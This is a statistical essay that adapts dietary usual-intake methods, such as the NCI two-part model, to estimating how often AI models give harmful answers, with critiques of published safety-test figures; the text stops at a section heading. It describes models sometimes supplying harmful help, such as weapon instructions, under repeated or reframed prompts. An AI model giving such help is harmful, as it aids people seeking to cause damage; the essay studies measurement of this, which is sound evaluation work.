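# Estimating how often an AI model produces harmful outputs from few, imperfectly judged samples, with methods from dietary assessment

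## Why a few judged samples misstate how often a model fails

A harmful-response rate is the share of a language model's answers that give a user help the developer wants the model to withhold, such as working instructions for a weapon. AI companies measure it before they release a model. They write or collect test prompts, send each one to the model once or several times, label every answer harmful or harmless, and publish the percentage that are harmful. This percentage is harder to interpret than to calculate because it comes from a small sample of behaviour that varies.

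Some of the variation is between answers to the same prompt. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge after a few words, and one can end in a refusal and the other in harmful instructions. The *prompt-level rate*, $p_i$, is the share of answers that would be harmful if the model answered prompt number $i$ indefinitely under fixed settings. Nobody can observe $p_i$ directly, so a tester has to estimate it from a small sample, such as the number of harmful answers out of five.

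Prompts also differ in how often they produce harmful outputs. A blunt request for a bomb recipe might succeed one time in ten thousand, and the same request framed as a novelist's research question one time in five. A test set contains both kinds, and the tester does not know in advance which prompts are which.

Someone then has to decide which answers are harmful. Labeling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to a second language model or to a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The *judge* is the model, classifier or person that labels the answers. Judges miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones.

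### The same problem in nutrition research

Nutrition researchers have similarly structured data. They want to know a person's *usual intake*, which is the long-run average daily intake of a food or nutrient, including days when the person doesn't consume it. The US National Cancer Institute's *Usual Dietary Intakes*, an overview for researchers, explains that the long run matters because dietary recommendations and most hypotheses about diet and health apply over time. But the data researchers can actually collect come from a *24-hour recall*, an interview in which a person reports everything they ate and drank the previous day.

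A dietary recall records what a person ate on one day. If someone eats fish every Friday, a recall for a Tuesday would make them look as if they never eat it, and a recall for a Friday would make them look as if they eat it daily. A questionnaire about the past year would measure the habit directly, but the National Cancer Institute's *Learn More about Usual Dietary Intake* warns that such questionnaires carry appreciable bias and ranks recalls among the least biased instruments available. Researchers therefore accept that each recall covers only one day. For many foods and nutrients, especially those that people consume only now and then, intake varies more from day to day in one person than it does between people.

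According to the National Cancer Institute, day-to-day variation does not bias the estimated mean intake of a group. But it makes the distribution of single-day intakes wider than the distribution of usual intakes, so a researcher who counts the people above or below a standard will get a biased answer. Averaging two days per person does not remove the bias.

The correspondence with a safety test runs as follows.

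| Dietary survey | Safety test |
|---|---|
| Person | Prompt |
| One day of eating | One sampled response |
| 24-hour recall of that day | Judge's label on that response |
| Food eaten on some days | Harm that occurs on some tries |
| A person's usual intake | Prompt-level rate, $p_i$ |

The analogy with dietary assessment is loose in places. A dietary recall yields an amount, while a judge's label is usually just yes or no. Neighbouring days tend to share leftovers and routines, and the National Cancer Institute prefers repeat recalls on non-consecutive days. Separately sampled answers to one prompt have no such tie, which makes the tester's job easier. No published work appears to apply usual-intake methods by name to AI systems, so using them this way is a proposal, though researchers have tested its parts separately.

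### Three quantities behind one percentage

People who quote a harmful-response rate may have any of three different things in mind.

The *usual rate*, $\mu$, is the average of the prompt-level rates over a stated population of prompts. It is the share of answers that will be harmful over many prompts from that population.

The distribution of prompt-level rates describes how failures spread across prompts. A typical summary is the share of prompts with a failure rate above 10%. Two models can have the same usual rate even if one fails rarely on every prompt and the other fails constantly on a handful of prompts. A developer would repair these two models differently.

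The rate of harmful answers to a specific prompt matters when someone can send that prompt repeatedly. If $p_i$ is 2%, a user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also allows repeated attempts. Attackers adjust their strategy as they go, and the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

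Call the number of test prompts $n$, the number of responses per prompt $m$, and the number of harmful responses to prompt $i$ $x_i$. The plain average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{m}.$$

If the judge is accurate, each response to prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being labeled harmful, so $x_i/m$ equals $p_i$ on average. Overestimates on some prompts cancel underestimates on others, so the plain average $\hat\mu$ is right on average for the usual rate of the population from which the tester drew the prompts. This holds even with one response per prompt. With few prompts the estimate can still be some way off, but it is not biased in either direction. The plain average corresponds to the group mean in a dietary survey, which is right on average for the same reason.

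The other two quantities don't come out so well. Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts with five responses each and a judge that never errs. Of these prompts, 900 have a true rate of 1% and 100 have a true rate of 30%. The usual rate is 3.9%, and the tester should expect 195 harmful answers out of 5,000, which is also 3.9%. The prompts themselves would, on average, sort like this:

| Harmful answers out of 5 | Observed rate | Prompts | With true rate 1% | With true rate 30% |
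|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 873 | 856 | 17 |
| 1 | 20% | 79 | 43 | 36 |
| 2 | 40% | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| 3 or more | 60% or more | 16 | 0 | 16 |

A *naive estimate* treats each prompt's observed share of failures as its true rate. Here, that puts far too many prompts at both ends of the distribution. It assigns a zero failure rate to 873 prompts, although every prompt in the set fails sometimes and 17 of those 873 fail nearly a third of the time. It also puts 16 prompts' failure rates above 50%, although no prompt has a true rate above 30%.

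The naive share of prompts above 10% is 12.7%, against a true share of 10%. The two happen to be close with five responses per prompt, but for the same model and prompts, the same calculation gives 6.9% with two responses and 3.9% with one. Nutritionists correct for this by estimating how much of the observed spread is day-to-day variation and removing it, which requires repeat recalls from at least some of the people.

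Estimates for single prompts are worse. The naive estimate assigns a rate of 20% to each of the 79 prompts with one harmful answer out of five, but 43 of them have a rate of 1% and 36 have a rate of 30%. A tester cannot use the five labels to tell which group a prompt belongs to. Statistical modelling can recover the shape of the whole distribution, but it does not solve this problem. The National Cancer Institute likewise warns that its own method does not accurately estimate usual intake for individuals. A tester who needs the rate for one particular prompt has to sample that prompt many more times.

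### Chance, the judge and the choice of prompts

The only error in the invented test comes from chance in sampling, and more data will shrink it. Collecting more responses per prompt makes the estimated failure rate for each prompt more precise, and adding more prompts does the same for the average.

Collecting more responses does not correct a judge's consistent mistakes. If a judge consistently labels a certain kind of careful, harmless answer as harmful, the measured percentage will settle around the wrong number. This error also biases the estimate of the usual rate, so the plain average loses its one advantage. Correcting the error requires some responses that have a trusted human label as well as the judge's.

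The remaining source of error is the difference between test prompts and the prompts people send. The usual rate is defined for a stated population of prompts, and a test set that developers built to be hard represents hard prompts. OpenAI built its main benchmark of harmful requests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it cautions that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." A score on such a set can still show whether a new model does better than an old one on those cases, but using it to forecast the failure rate in ordinary use requires information about that use.

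### A published rate from 2026

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. It includes a test of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message), the model's responses did not facilitate the requested harm for 94.67% of prompts (±0.73 points), so the harmful-response rate was 5.33%.

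On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, the same model gave harmless responses 99.53% of the time, ±0.08 points. With the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the harmful-response rate drops to 0.47%, about one eleventh of the other figure. A usual rate holds for one configuration, so neither figure is the model's "real" rate. The National Cancer Institute similarly describes an omnivore who suddenly turns vegan as having two usual intakes, one before the change and one after. Both harmful-response rates also leave out further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

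Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts this test used, how many times each was repeated or which judge scored the responses, and it refers readers to the card of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for the method. Without the two counts, readers can't tell whether the test covered many prompts once or fewer prompts many times, and they can't work it out from the margins. If the margins were ordinary 95% intervals for independent responses, ±0.73 would imply roughly 3,600 responses and ±0.08 roughly 28,000, for the same model in the same table. The two runs may have differed in size, or the margins may allow for something other than independent draws.

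The grading also makes the 5.33% uncertain. Anthropic calls it "deliberately conservative", meaning that the judge flags borderline answers so that staff can see a wider variety of possible failures. In one flagged answer, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many flagged answers discouraged drug use. A stricter definition of harm would presumably lower the rate, but Anthropic gives no comparison with human labels, so the size of the drop is unknown.

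Another test in the card comes closer to what a usual-intake analysis needs. Anthropic gave the model the tools of Claude Code, its programming agent, and ran each of 61 malicious prompts 10 times. The model refused in 90.3% of runs, so about 59 of the 610 runs did not end in a refusal. All 59 could come from just six prompts, nearly a tenth of the set, if the model never refused five of them and refused the sixth only once. They could also come from 59 prompts that the model failed to refuse once each, which would mean a small weakness on nearly every prompt. Ten runs per prompt would give Anthropic the counts to tell these cases apart, but the published table has only the total. It does not name the judge for this test either.

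Even the overall refusal rate is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic described the test in the same terms in its earlier card for Claude Opus 5, with 61 malicious prompts run 10 times each, but reported a refusal rate of 89.00% for Opus 5, compared with 83.6% in the later card. If the prompts were unchanged and only the samples were new, the difference between two such results would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of at most about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.4-point gap. The difference between models also changed, with Opus 5 trailing Claude Mythos 5 by about one point in the earlier card and by seven in the later one. Anthropic attributes the changes to "evaluation updates" and does not specify whether it altered the prompts, the tools or the judge.

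## How nutritionists separate day-to-day variation from long-run intake

Nutritionists can sometimes separate day-to-day variation from real differences between people using two days of recall per person. They developed this method for nutrients that nearly everyone consumes every day, such as protein and vitamin C. Foods that many people skip on a given day need a more elaborate model.

### One day's intake as a sum

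Kevin Dodd, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, starts from one assumption in *Estimating usual intake distributions for dietary components consumed daily* (2011), a lecture for researchers. The assumption is that recalls are right on average: if one person gave recalls for very many days, the errors would cancel and the average would equal that person's usual intake. The intake that person $i$ reports for day $j$ is then

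$$R_{ij} = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean usual intake of the group, and $u_i$ is the gap between person $i$'s usual intake and that mean. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the gap between one day's report and the person's usual intake, which includes real changes in diet as well as random slips of memory. The $u_i$ average to zero over people, and the $\varepsilon_{ij}$ average to zero over one person's days.

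Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Call the variance of usual intakes between people $\sigma_b^2$ and the variance of one person's days $\sigma_w^2$. If each person reports $m$ days and the researcher averages them, the daily deviations partly cancel, and the variance of these averages is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}.$$

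The researcher wants only $\sigma_b^2$. The rest of the variance is surplus, which shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. The mean of the averages is still $\mu$, since both kinds of deviation average to zero.

Suppose usual intakes are normally distributed with $\sigma_b = 1$, daily deviations are also normal with $\sigma_w = 1.5$, and a researcher wants to know how many people have a usual intake more than 2 units above the mean.

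| Days averaged per person | Standard deviation | Share more than 2 units above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 1.04 | 2.7% |
| Usual intake | 1.00 | 2.3% |

With two days per person, the naive share is nearly four times the true one. The invented numbers are not extreme, since real intakes often vary more between days than between people. Recording enough days for the surplus to average out is impractical. According to the National Research Council's *Nutrient Adequacy* (1986), which introduced this correction to US dietary surveys, estimating one adult's usual energy intake to within roughly 10% takes about three weeks of records.

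### Why some people have to report twice

A survey with one recall per person gives only the sum of the two variances, which is 3.25 in the example. That total could be 1 between people and 2.25 between days, or 3.25 between people and 0 between days if each person ate the same amount every day. One-day data are consistent with both cases, but the share of people with a usual intake more than 2 units above the mean would be 2.3% in the first and 13.4% in the second.

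A second recall from the same person can separate day-to-day variation from long-run intake. Subtracting one day's report from the other removes $\mu$ and $u_i$, leaving $\varepsilon_{i1} - \varepsilon_{i2}$. The average square of this difference is $2\sigma_w^2$, so half of it estimates the day-to-day variance. Subtracting that estimate from the variance of single-day reports leaves an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$.

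The National Research Council analyzed the protein intake of 1,752 men who each reported three days of eating in a national survey of 1977–78. It took the logarithm of each day's intake and applied analysis of variance, which splits total variance into its sources. Differences among each man's own days gave a within-man variance of $\sigma_w^2 = 0.165$. Differences between the men gave 0.409, which estimates $3\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$ when each man contributes three days. Subtracting 0.165 and dividing by three gives a between-man variance of $\sigma_b^2 = 0.081$, so day-to-day variation made up about two thirds of the variance in a single day's report.

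Not everyone in a survey has to report twice. Two days of reports give very little information about how much one person's diet varies, so researchers usually assume that $\sigma_w^2$ is the same for everyone and pool the differences between people's first and second reports. Dodd's personal rule of thumb is to have 50 to 100 second recalls. Under the National Cancer Institute's *Data Capture Recommendations*, the people who repeat the interview should represent the whole sample, and their two recalls should fall on different days of the week. If a survey has no repeats, researchers may be able to borrow the ratio of the two variances from a study of similar people, but the accuracy of the corrected distribution then depends on how closely the two groups match.

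Assuming that everyone has the same $\sigma_w^2$ is convenient but can be wrong. When a listener asked Dodd about ethnic groups whose diets vary by different amounts from day to day, he suggested analyzing such groups separately.

### Transforming, shrinking and transforming back

The distribution of real intakes has a long right tail, so it is not normal. A person whose usual intake is 100 units can eat 300 on a feast day but can never eat less than 0. Researchers therefore first apply a function $g$, such as a logarithm or a square root, that pulls in the large values and makes the distribution roughly symmetric. They then estimate $\mu$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ on this new scale.

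They then move each person's mean, $\bar R_i$, towards the group mean:

$$r_i = \hat\mu + (\bar R_i - \hat\mu)\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_b^2}{\hat\sigma_b^2 + \hat\sigma_w^2/m}}.$$

The hats mark estimates. The square root is the standard deviation the distribution should have divided by the one it has, so rescaling gives the values the right spread. In the invented example it is $1/\sqrt{2.125}$, or 0.69. Someone whose two-day mean was 2 units above the group mean moves to 1.37 units above it. Only the 2.3% of people whose two-day means are more than 2.92 units above the group mean remain more than 2 units above it after rescaling.

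A researcher can also skip the observed means at this step and draw thousands of artificial usual intakes from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma_b^2$. This gives a smoother curve but relies more on the assumption that the transformed usual intakes are normal. Dodd recommends comparing the two results, since a large difference suggests that the model is wrong.

The last step converts the values back to grams or milligrams. Reversing $g$ is not enough, because usual intake is an average of grams, and averaging on a different scale loses part of it. Suppose someone alternates between 4 and 16 grams of a nutrient a day, so their usual intake is 10 grams. The square roots are 2 and 4, their average is 3, and squaring that gives 9 grams. The missing gram equals the variance of the daily square roots.

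The remedy is to consider all the days that a person at a given point on the transformed scale might have, convert each one back to grams, and only then take the average. Because the possible days form a continuous range, this average is an integral:

$$T(u) = \int g^{-1}(\mu + u + e)\, f(e)\, de.$$

$T(u)$ is the usual intake of a person whose deviation from the group mean is $u$, $g^{-1}$ reverses the transformation, and $f$ is the normal distribution of daily deviations, with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The researcher removed day-to-day variation from the comparison between people but has to include it here, because it affects each person's average.

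For logarithms, the integral has a simple solution, which is to reverse the logarithm and then multiply by $e^{\sigma_w^2/2}$. The National Research Council reversed the logarithm but left out the multiplication. If daily intakes are normal on the log scale, this gives a person's median daily intake, which is lower than the mean. With the variances the Council estimated for men, the median is about 8% below the mean for protein and 31% below it for vitamin A, which varies much more from day to day. Later methods differ mainly in how they calculate or approximate the integral.

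### The right spread for a group and the best guess for a person

The rescaled means look like improved estimates for individuals, but Dodd cautions that they are not meant as such. They describe the population. The best prediction for one person requires a stronger pull towards the group mean, by the same fraction without the square root:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}.$$

In the example this is 0.47, so a person whose two-day mean is 2 units above average has a predicted usual intake only 0.94 units above average. That person may habitually eat that much, or may be closer to average and have had two heavy days. The second explanation is correct more often because many more people are close to average.

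| Value assigned to each person | Deviation multiplied by | Standard deviation of the set | Share above 2 units | Typical error for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day mean | 1.00 | 1.46 | 8.5% | 1.06 |
| Rescaled mean | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 0.79 |
| Best individual prediction | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.2% | 0.73 |

The individual predictions have the lowest typical error (the square root of the average squared error), but counting how many of them exceed 2 units would give less than a tenth of the true number. People with the same two-day mean have different usual intakes, but the prediction gives them all the same value, so the predictions vary less than the true usual intakes do.

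The rescaled means have the right spread, but they often put the wrong people in the tail. Only about three in ten people with a rescaled mean more than 2 units above average have a usual intake that high. The total number of people in the tail is still right because the method misses as many people as it wrongly includes. Rescaled means are therefore good enough for a survey that reports a percentage, but not for a doctor choosing whom to treat.

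### From the 1986 report to the Iowa State method

The US Department of Agriculture asked the National Research Council how to judge from surveys whether people's diets were adequate. The resulting report was new in applying existing statistics to national surveys, and its references include a 1953 textbook on statistical astronomy. The application was rough in places. The Council log-transformed the data for every nutrient, although it would have preferred a transformation suited to each. Its data covered consecutive days, the first recorded by interview and the others in food diaries, and it counted any difference between the two techniques as day-to-day variation.

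The nutritionist D. Mark Hegsted, a member of the committee, published a dissent in the same volume. He expected the committee's whole approach, which also compared intakes with estimated nutrient requirements, to grossly overstate malnutrition, partly because two or three days of data will inevitably include unusually low days for some people. He granted that subtracting the day-to-day variance reduces this problem but denied that it removes it. If the model holds, the subtraction does remove the problem on average, even with two days of data. But the model does not hold for Hegsted's example, a person who gets enough vitamin A from one rich source eaten once a week, because a mixture of many low days and a rare very high one is hard to transform into a normal distribution.

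His other objection, that people underreport what they eat, has held up better. People forget food they ate more readily than they invent food they did not eat, and some studies had found that reports fell short of true energy intake by 30 to 40%. Repeat recalls cannot reveal this bias. If everyone reports 80% of what they eat, both of a person's recalls are too low by the same proportion, so comparing them does not show the error. The National Research Council acknowledged that its adjustment leaves such bias in place, and Dodd acknowledges the same 25 years later. He calls it a "working assumption" that recalls are right on average, which researchers need because only a few nutrients have an independent biological measure to check against.

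Statisticians at Iowa State University developed the method further with the Department of Agriculture. In *A Transformation Approach to Estimating Usual Intake Distributions* (1990), Nusser, Carriquiry and colleagues transformed intakes to a normal scale, predicted usual intakes there and converted them back. They published the mature version in 1996 as *A Semiparametric Transformation Approach to Estimating Usual Daily Intake Distributions*. It replaces the single logarithm with a power, such as a square root, followed by a flexible curve of joined polynomial pieces, so that the transformation fits each nutrient's distribution. It then separates the two variances on the normal scale and converts back to the original units with a function designed for that purpose.

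The Iowa State method first adjusts the raw reports for effects such as the day of the week. It also corrects later interviews to match the first, as *Development of an approach for estimating usual nutrient intake distributions* (1997) explains. This correction assumes that people answer most accurately in the first interview, which the variances can't confirm. The method needs reports from two independent days, or three consecutive ones, for at least some of the people sampled. In a 1995 version of the Iowa State paper, Nusser, Carriquiry and Dodd reported that the method worked well on survey data for dietary components that people consume nearly every day.

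### A corrected estimate of children's diets

Ignoring day-to-day variation can change a conclusion about public health. Zhang, Midthune and colleagues (2011), in *A New Multivariate Measurement Error Model with Zero-Inflated Dietary Data*, studied 2,638 American children aged two to eight, with one or two recalls each, to estimate the distribution of Healthy Eating Index-2005 scores. The index rates a diet from 0 to 100 against federal guidelines by adding 12 component scores for items such as fruit, milk and sodium. The paper's model still separates variation between people from variation between days, but it covers all the components and total energy at once, with an extra part for the components that many children skip on a given day.

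Raymond Carroll, one of the study's authors, compared the corrected and uncorrected results in *Estimating the Distribution of Dietary Consumption Patterns* (2014). Based on a single recall, nearly 30% of the children had an alarmingly poor diet, defined as a score of 40 or less. After correction, the figure was about 10%.

The gap probably comes from ceilings on the component scores as well as from excess spread. A child earns the full 5 points for fruit at 0.8 cups per 1,000 calories. Take a child who eats 1.6 cups per 1,000 calories one day and no fruit the next, with the same calories on both days. The child's usual intake earns 5 points, but the two days earn 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Ceilings can therefore make the mean of single-day scores too low, even though the mean of the underlying intakes is right. Carroll does not report how much of the gap comes from each effect.

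The 10% is a model's estimate, and it cannot be checked directly because nobody knows these children's true long-run diets. A separately written program gave almost identical results, so a coding error is unlikely. But both programs would share any mistake in the model, for example if recalls are not right on average, as it assumes.

The estimates still influenced policy. In 2010 a White House task force on childhood obesity wanted to set a goal of every child scoring at least 80 by 2030. According to Carroll, it chose a more realistic target after learning that only about 10% of young children scored 66 or higher.

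## Foods eaten only on some days: the two-part model

The correction for day-to-day variation starts with a function that gives daily intakes a roughly normal distribution. For a food that many people skip on a given day, no such function exists. In the Eating at America's Table Study (EATS), 965 American adults completed four recalls each over a year, and 36% of the men reported no whole grains on the first day. Their intakes, as Tooze shows in *Estimating usual intake distributions for dietary components consumed episodically*, form a tall spike at zero and then a long tail, which ends with a man who ate more than 11 ounce equivalents. (One ounce equivalent is about a slice of bread.)

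A transformation gives equal values the same new value, so the men at zero still form a spike, and a normal distribution has no spikes. Zero also has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every intake gets around this, but then the result depends on the constant. Suppose 36% of reports are zero and the rest are close to 1 ounce. If the constant is 0.01, the zeros are 4.6 units below the other reports on the log scale, and that gap alone creates a variance of 4.9. If the constant is 0.001, the variance is 11.

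Leaving out the zeros would fix the shape of the distribution, but the result would describe only the days on which people eat whole grains, and we could not tell from it how many such days there are.

### How often and how much

Tooze, Midthune and colleagues (2006), in *A New Statistical Method for Estimating the Usual Intake*, split usual intake into two quantities and modelled both. The approach is now known as the NCI method, after the National Cancer Institute. It writes the usual intake of person $i$ as

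$$T_i = p_i \times A_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the person eats the food on a given day, and $A_i$ is the average amount on the days when they do. Someone who eats a food on eight days out of ten, and averages two thirds of a cup on those days, has a usual intake of about half a cup. The probability $p_i$ is the dietary counterpart of a prompt-level rate. Tooze suggests a two-part model once more than 5 to 10% of reports are zero.

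The probability part is a logistic regression. If $R_{ij}$ is the amount that person $i$ reports for day $j$, then

$$\Pr(R_{ij} > 0 \mid i) = h(\beta_{10} + \beta_1 X_{1i} + u_{1i}), \qquad h(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $h$ turns any number into a probability. $X_{1i}$ stands for known characteristics, such as age and sex, and is optional. The *person effect* $u_{1i}$ is whatever else makes this person eat the food more or less often than others. The model treats this effect, which nobody observes directly, as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero.

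The amount part uses only the days with the food:

$$g(R_{ij}) = \beta_{20} + \beta_2 X_{2i} + u_{2i} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad g(R) = \frac{R^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}.$$

Here $g$ is the Box-Cox transformation, a family of functions that includes a rescaled square root ($\lambda = 0.5$) and approaches the logarithm as $\lambda$ approaches zero, with $\lambda$ estimated from the data. The model has the same form as the one for daily nutrients. It includes a second person-level effect, $u_{2i}$, because some people usually eat larger portions than others, and a daily deviation, $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

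The two person effects can have a nonzero correlation $\rho$. People who eat a food often also tend to eat more of it at a time, perhaps because they like it. Tooze and her colleagues found this pattern in about 80% of the food groups they examined in EATS. Dark green vegetables were an exception, since people eat servings of about the same size however often they have them.

Because of the correlation, software has to fit both parts together. For each person, it calculates how likely the reports would be for every possible pair of person effects, and averages over the pairs. It multiplies these averages over people and searches for the parameter values that make the product as large as possible:

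$$L = \prod_i \iint \Big[\prod_j \Pr(\text{eaten or not on day } j \mid u_1)\Big]\Big[\prod_{j:\,R_{ij}>0} f(R_{ij} \mid u_2)\Big]\,\phi(u_1,u_2)\,du_1\,du_2.$$

The function $f$ is the density of the reported amounts, and $\phi$ is the bivariate normal density of the two person effects. If $\rho$ were zero, the double integral would split into two single integrals, and a researcher could fit each part separately with standard software.

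### What the correlation does to the estimates

Tooze's fit to the men in EATS shows roughly how much this matters. The standard deviations, converted from the scales the software uses, are 1.28 for $u_{1i}$, 0.67 for $u_{2i}$ and 1.14 for $\varepsilon_{ij}$. The transformation has $\lambda = 0.31$, and the correlation between the person effects is 0.73. Tooze describes the correlation for whole grains as about 0.3, but that figure probably refers to the raw reports, where day-to-day variation adds noise to both quantities.

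These values imply the following intakes for three men. Each man's portion effect is the one the correlation predicts from how often he eats whole grains.

| Tendency to eat whole grains | Days with whole grains | Average on those days (oz) | Usual intake (oz a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the middle | 37% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| In the middle | 67% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| One standard deviation above the middle | 88% | 2.8 | 2.5 |

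The man in the bottom row eats whole grains on 2.4 times as many days as the man in the top row, but his usual intake is five times as high. The man in the middle row eats them on 67% of days, while the average over all men is about 64%, consistent with the share of zeros in the data. The two percentages differ because $h$ is nonlinear. *Chronic exposure assessment, episodically consumed foods*, part of the software documentation of RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, also distinguishes the median probability from the mean.

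Fitting the two parts separately also distorts the amounts. Men who eat whole grains more often contribute more days to the amount data, and they eat larger portions, so those days overstate what a typical man eats. In Tooze's separate fit, a typical man averages 2.2 ounces on an eating day, compared with 2.0 in the joint fit. The joint fit is clearly better. Adding one parameter, $\rho$, lowers minus twice the log-likelihood by 36 points, and a drop of about 4 would have been statistically significant.

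According to *A simplified approach to estimating the distribution of occasionally-consumed dietary components* (Chernova and Solis-Trapala, 2016), ignoring a positive correlation can lead to overestimating the amounts for people who rarely consume something and underestimating them for people who often do. In the paper's alcohol data, ignoring the correlation also changed a conclusion about which characteristics matter. One predictor had a p-value of 0.062 in the model without correlation and 0.016 in the model with it, so it met the usual 0.05 cutoff only in the second.

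### From the fitted model to a distribution

Fitting the model produces only a few parameters. To get the distribution of usual intakes from them, the National Cancer Institute creates an artificial population with 100 pseudo-persons for every person in the survey. Each pseudo-person keeps the real person's age, sex and other characteristics but receives a new pair of person effects, drawn at random from the fitted bivariate normal distribution.

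The probability $p_i$ follows directly from $u_{1i}$. To get the amount $A_i$, the software averages over the days a pseudo-person might have, as it does for daily nutrients. It originally used an approximate formula for this and later a weighted sum over nine representative days. Tooze recommends the sum because the formula works less well when intake varies much more between days than between people. Multiplying $p_i$ by $A_i$ gives the pseudo-person's usual intake, and the share of pseudo-persons above a threshold estimates the share of the population above it.

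Random draws make the result slightly different on each run, and the differences shrink most slowly in the tails, which are often the part researchers want to know about. Chernova and Solis-Trapala therefore replaced the draws with numerical integration, which gives the same result every time.

### The assumptions

Tooze states what the method requires of the recalls. The most demanding requirement is that a person reports a food if and only if they ate it, so that

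$$\Pr(R_{ij} > 0 \mid i) = \Pr(T_{ij} > 0 \mid i) = p_i,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the amount person $i$ really ate on day $j$. A forgotten snack counts as a day without the food, and the model has no way to detect it.

Reported amounts can be wrong on any one day, but they must be right on average over the days when the person reports eating the food: $E[R_{ij} \mid i, R_{ij} > 0] = A_i$. Together with the previous assumption, this makes recalls right on average for usual intake, $E[R_{ij} \mid i] = p_i A_i = T_i$. On the Box-Cox scale, the errors must also add to the person's level and be independent of that level and of each other. Leftovers violate this independence because they link one day's intake to another's, and the NCI method does not model such links.

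The method also assumes that both person effects are normally distributed, so it gives everyone some chance of eating the food, even people who never eat it. The positive amounts must also have a single peak once transformed. If they have two, Tooze says the method will not work as it should, but she had not simulated how large the error would be. She advises researchers to plot their data first.

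Sarkar, Pati and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Copula Density Deconvolution for Zero-Inflated Data in Nutritional Epidemiology*, doubt that real diets meet these conditions. They argue that Box-Cox transformations almost never produce normality, constant variance and independence together. In the EATS data, people who eat more milk or whole grains on eating days also vary more in how much they eat from one such day to the next. Their alternative method estimates the shapes of the distributions from the data and makes the probability of eating depend directly on the usual amount. Raymond Carroll, a coauthor, also helped develop the NCI method.

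### A test with known answers

Since nobody knows real people's true usual intakes, Tooze and her colleagues tested the method on simulated people. They generated 300 data sets of 2,000 people each, with eating patterns like those of the women in EATS, and gave every person 365 days of whole-grain intake. They treated each person's 365-day average as the true usual intake. They then fitted the NCI model to only two of the days and compared the result with the true intake and with a plain two-day mean.

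| Whole grains per day | True share above | Two-day mean | NCI method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ oz | 86.1% | 65.9% | 87.3% |
| ½ oz | 75.8% | 57.9% | 76.2% |
| 1 oz | 44.5% | 38.4% | 43.3% |
| 2 oz | 9.2% | 16.1% | 8.3% |
| 3 oz | 1.2% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 oz | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The two-day mean overestimates the share of people who usually eat more than 3 ounces of whole grains, giving five times the true figure, and underestimates the share who usually eat more than a third of an ounce by 20 percentage points. The error changes direction somewhere between 1 and 2 ounces. At low thresholds, it comes mostly from people who eat whole grains regularly but happened to eat none on either day. Someone who eats them on half of all days has a 25% chance of missing both, and the two-day mean then puts their usual intake at zero. At high thresholds, the error comes from people who ate unusually large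 amounts on both days.

Whether the naive estimate is cautious therefore depends on the threshold. RIVM's *Chronic intake models* notes that plain individual means overstate the share of people with high intakes, yet basic assessments under the European Food Safety Authority's 2012 approach still use them. Using them is cautious for a contaminant that is harmful only in large amounts, but could understate the risk from one that is harmful in small amounts.

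The NCI estimates are all within 1.2 percentage points of the truth, but the test favoured the NCI method. The simulated people had correlated probabilities and amounts, as the model assumes, so the model was unlikely to fail. The true values were averages of simulated recalls, so the test could not check whether people report accurately. The table also shows averages over 300 data sets, in which the errors of single surveys cancel.

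In EATS, where the truth is unknown, the NCI method moves the estimates in the same directions as in the simulation. The four-day means put 78.7% of men above a third of an ounce and 13.5% above 3 ounces, while the NCI estimates are 89.7% and 11.1%. The corrections are smaller than in the simulation, as expected with four days of data instead of two.

*Evaluating Intake Estimation Methods for Young Children's Diets* (Zhu, Borger and colleagues, 2025) applied several methods to real data from 1,030 American five-year-olds, of whom only 122 had a second recall. Two NCI programs disagreed on whole grains. The one that handles one food at a time gave a mean usual intake of 1.07 ounces a day, while a newer one that models many foods together gave 0.78, close to the plain average of the first recalls, 0.76. For sodium and added sugars, which children consume daily, the two programs agreed to within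 about 1%.

Day-to-day variation does not bias a group's mean, so a model that raises the mean by 40% is probably wrong. The researchers did not find the cause, but the small number of repeat recalls may have contributed. Only people who ate the food on two recalled days show how much one person's portions vary, and Tooze recommends having at least 50 to 100 such people. The one-food program, which the National Cancer Institute no longer updates, also failed to reach a solution in five of the repeated fits used to calculate standard errors.

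### Other ways to model the probability of eating

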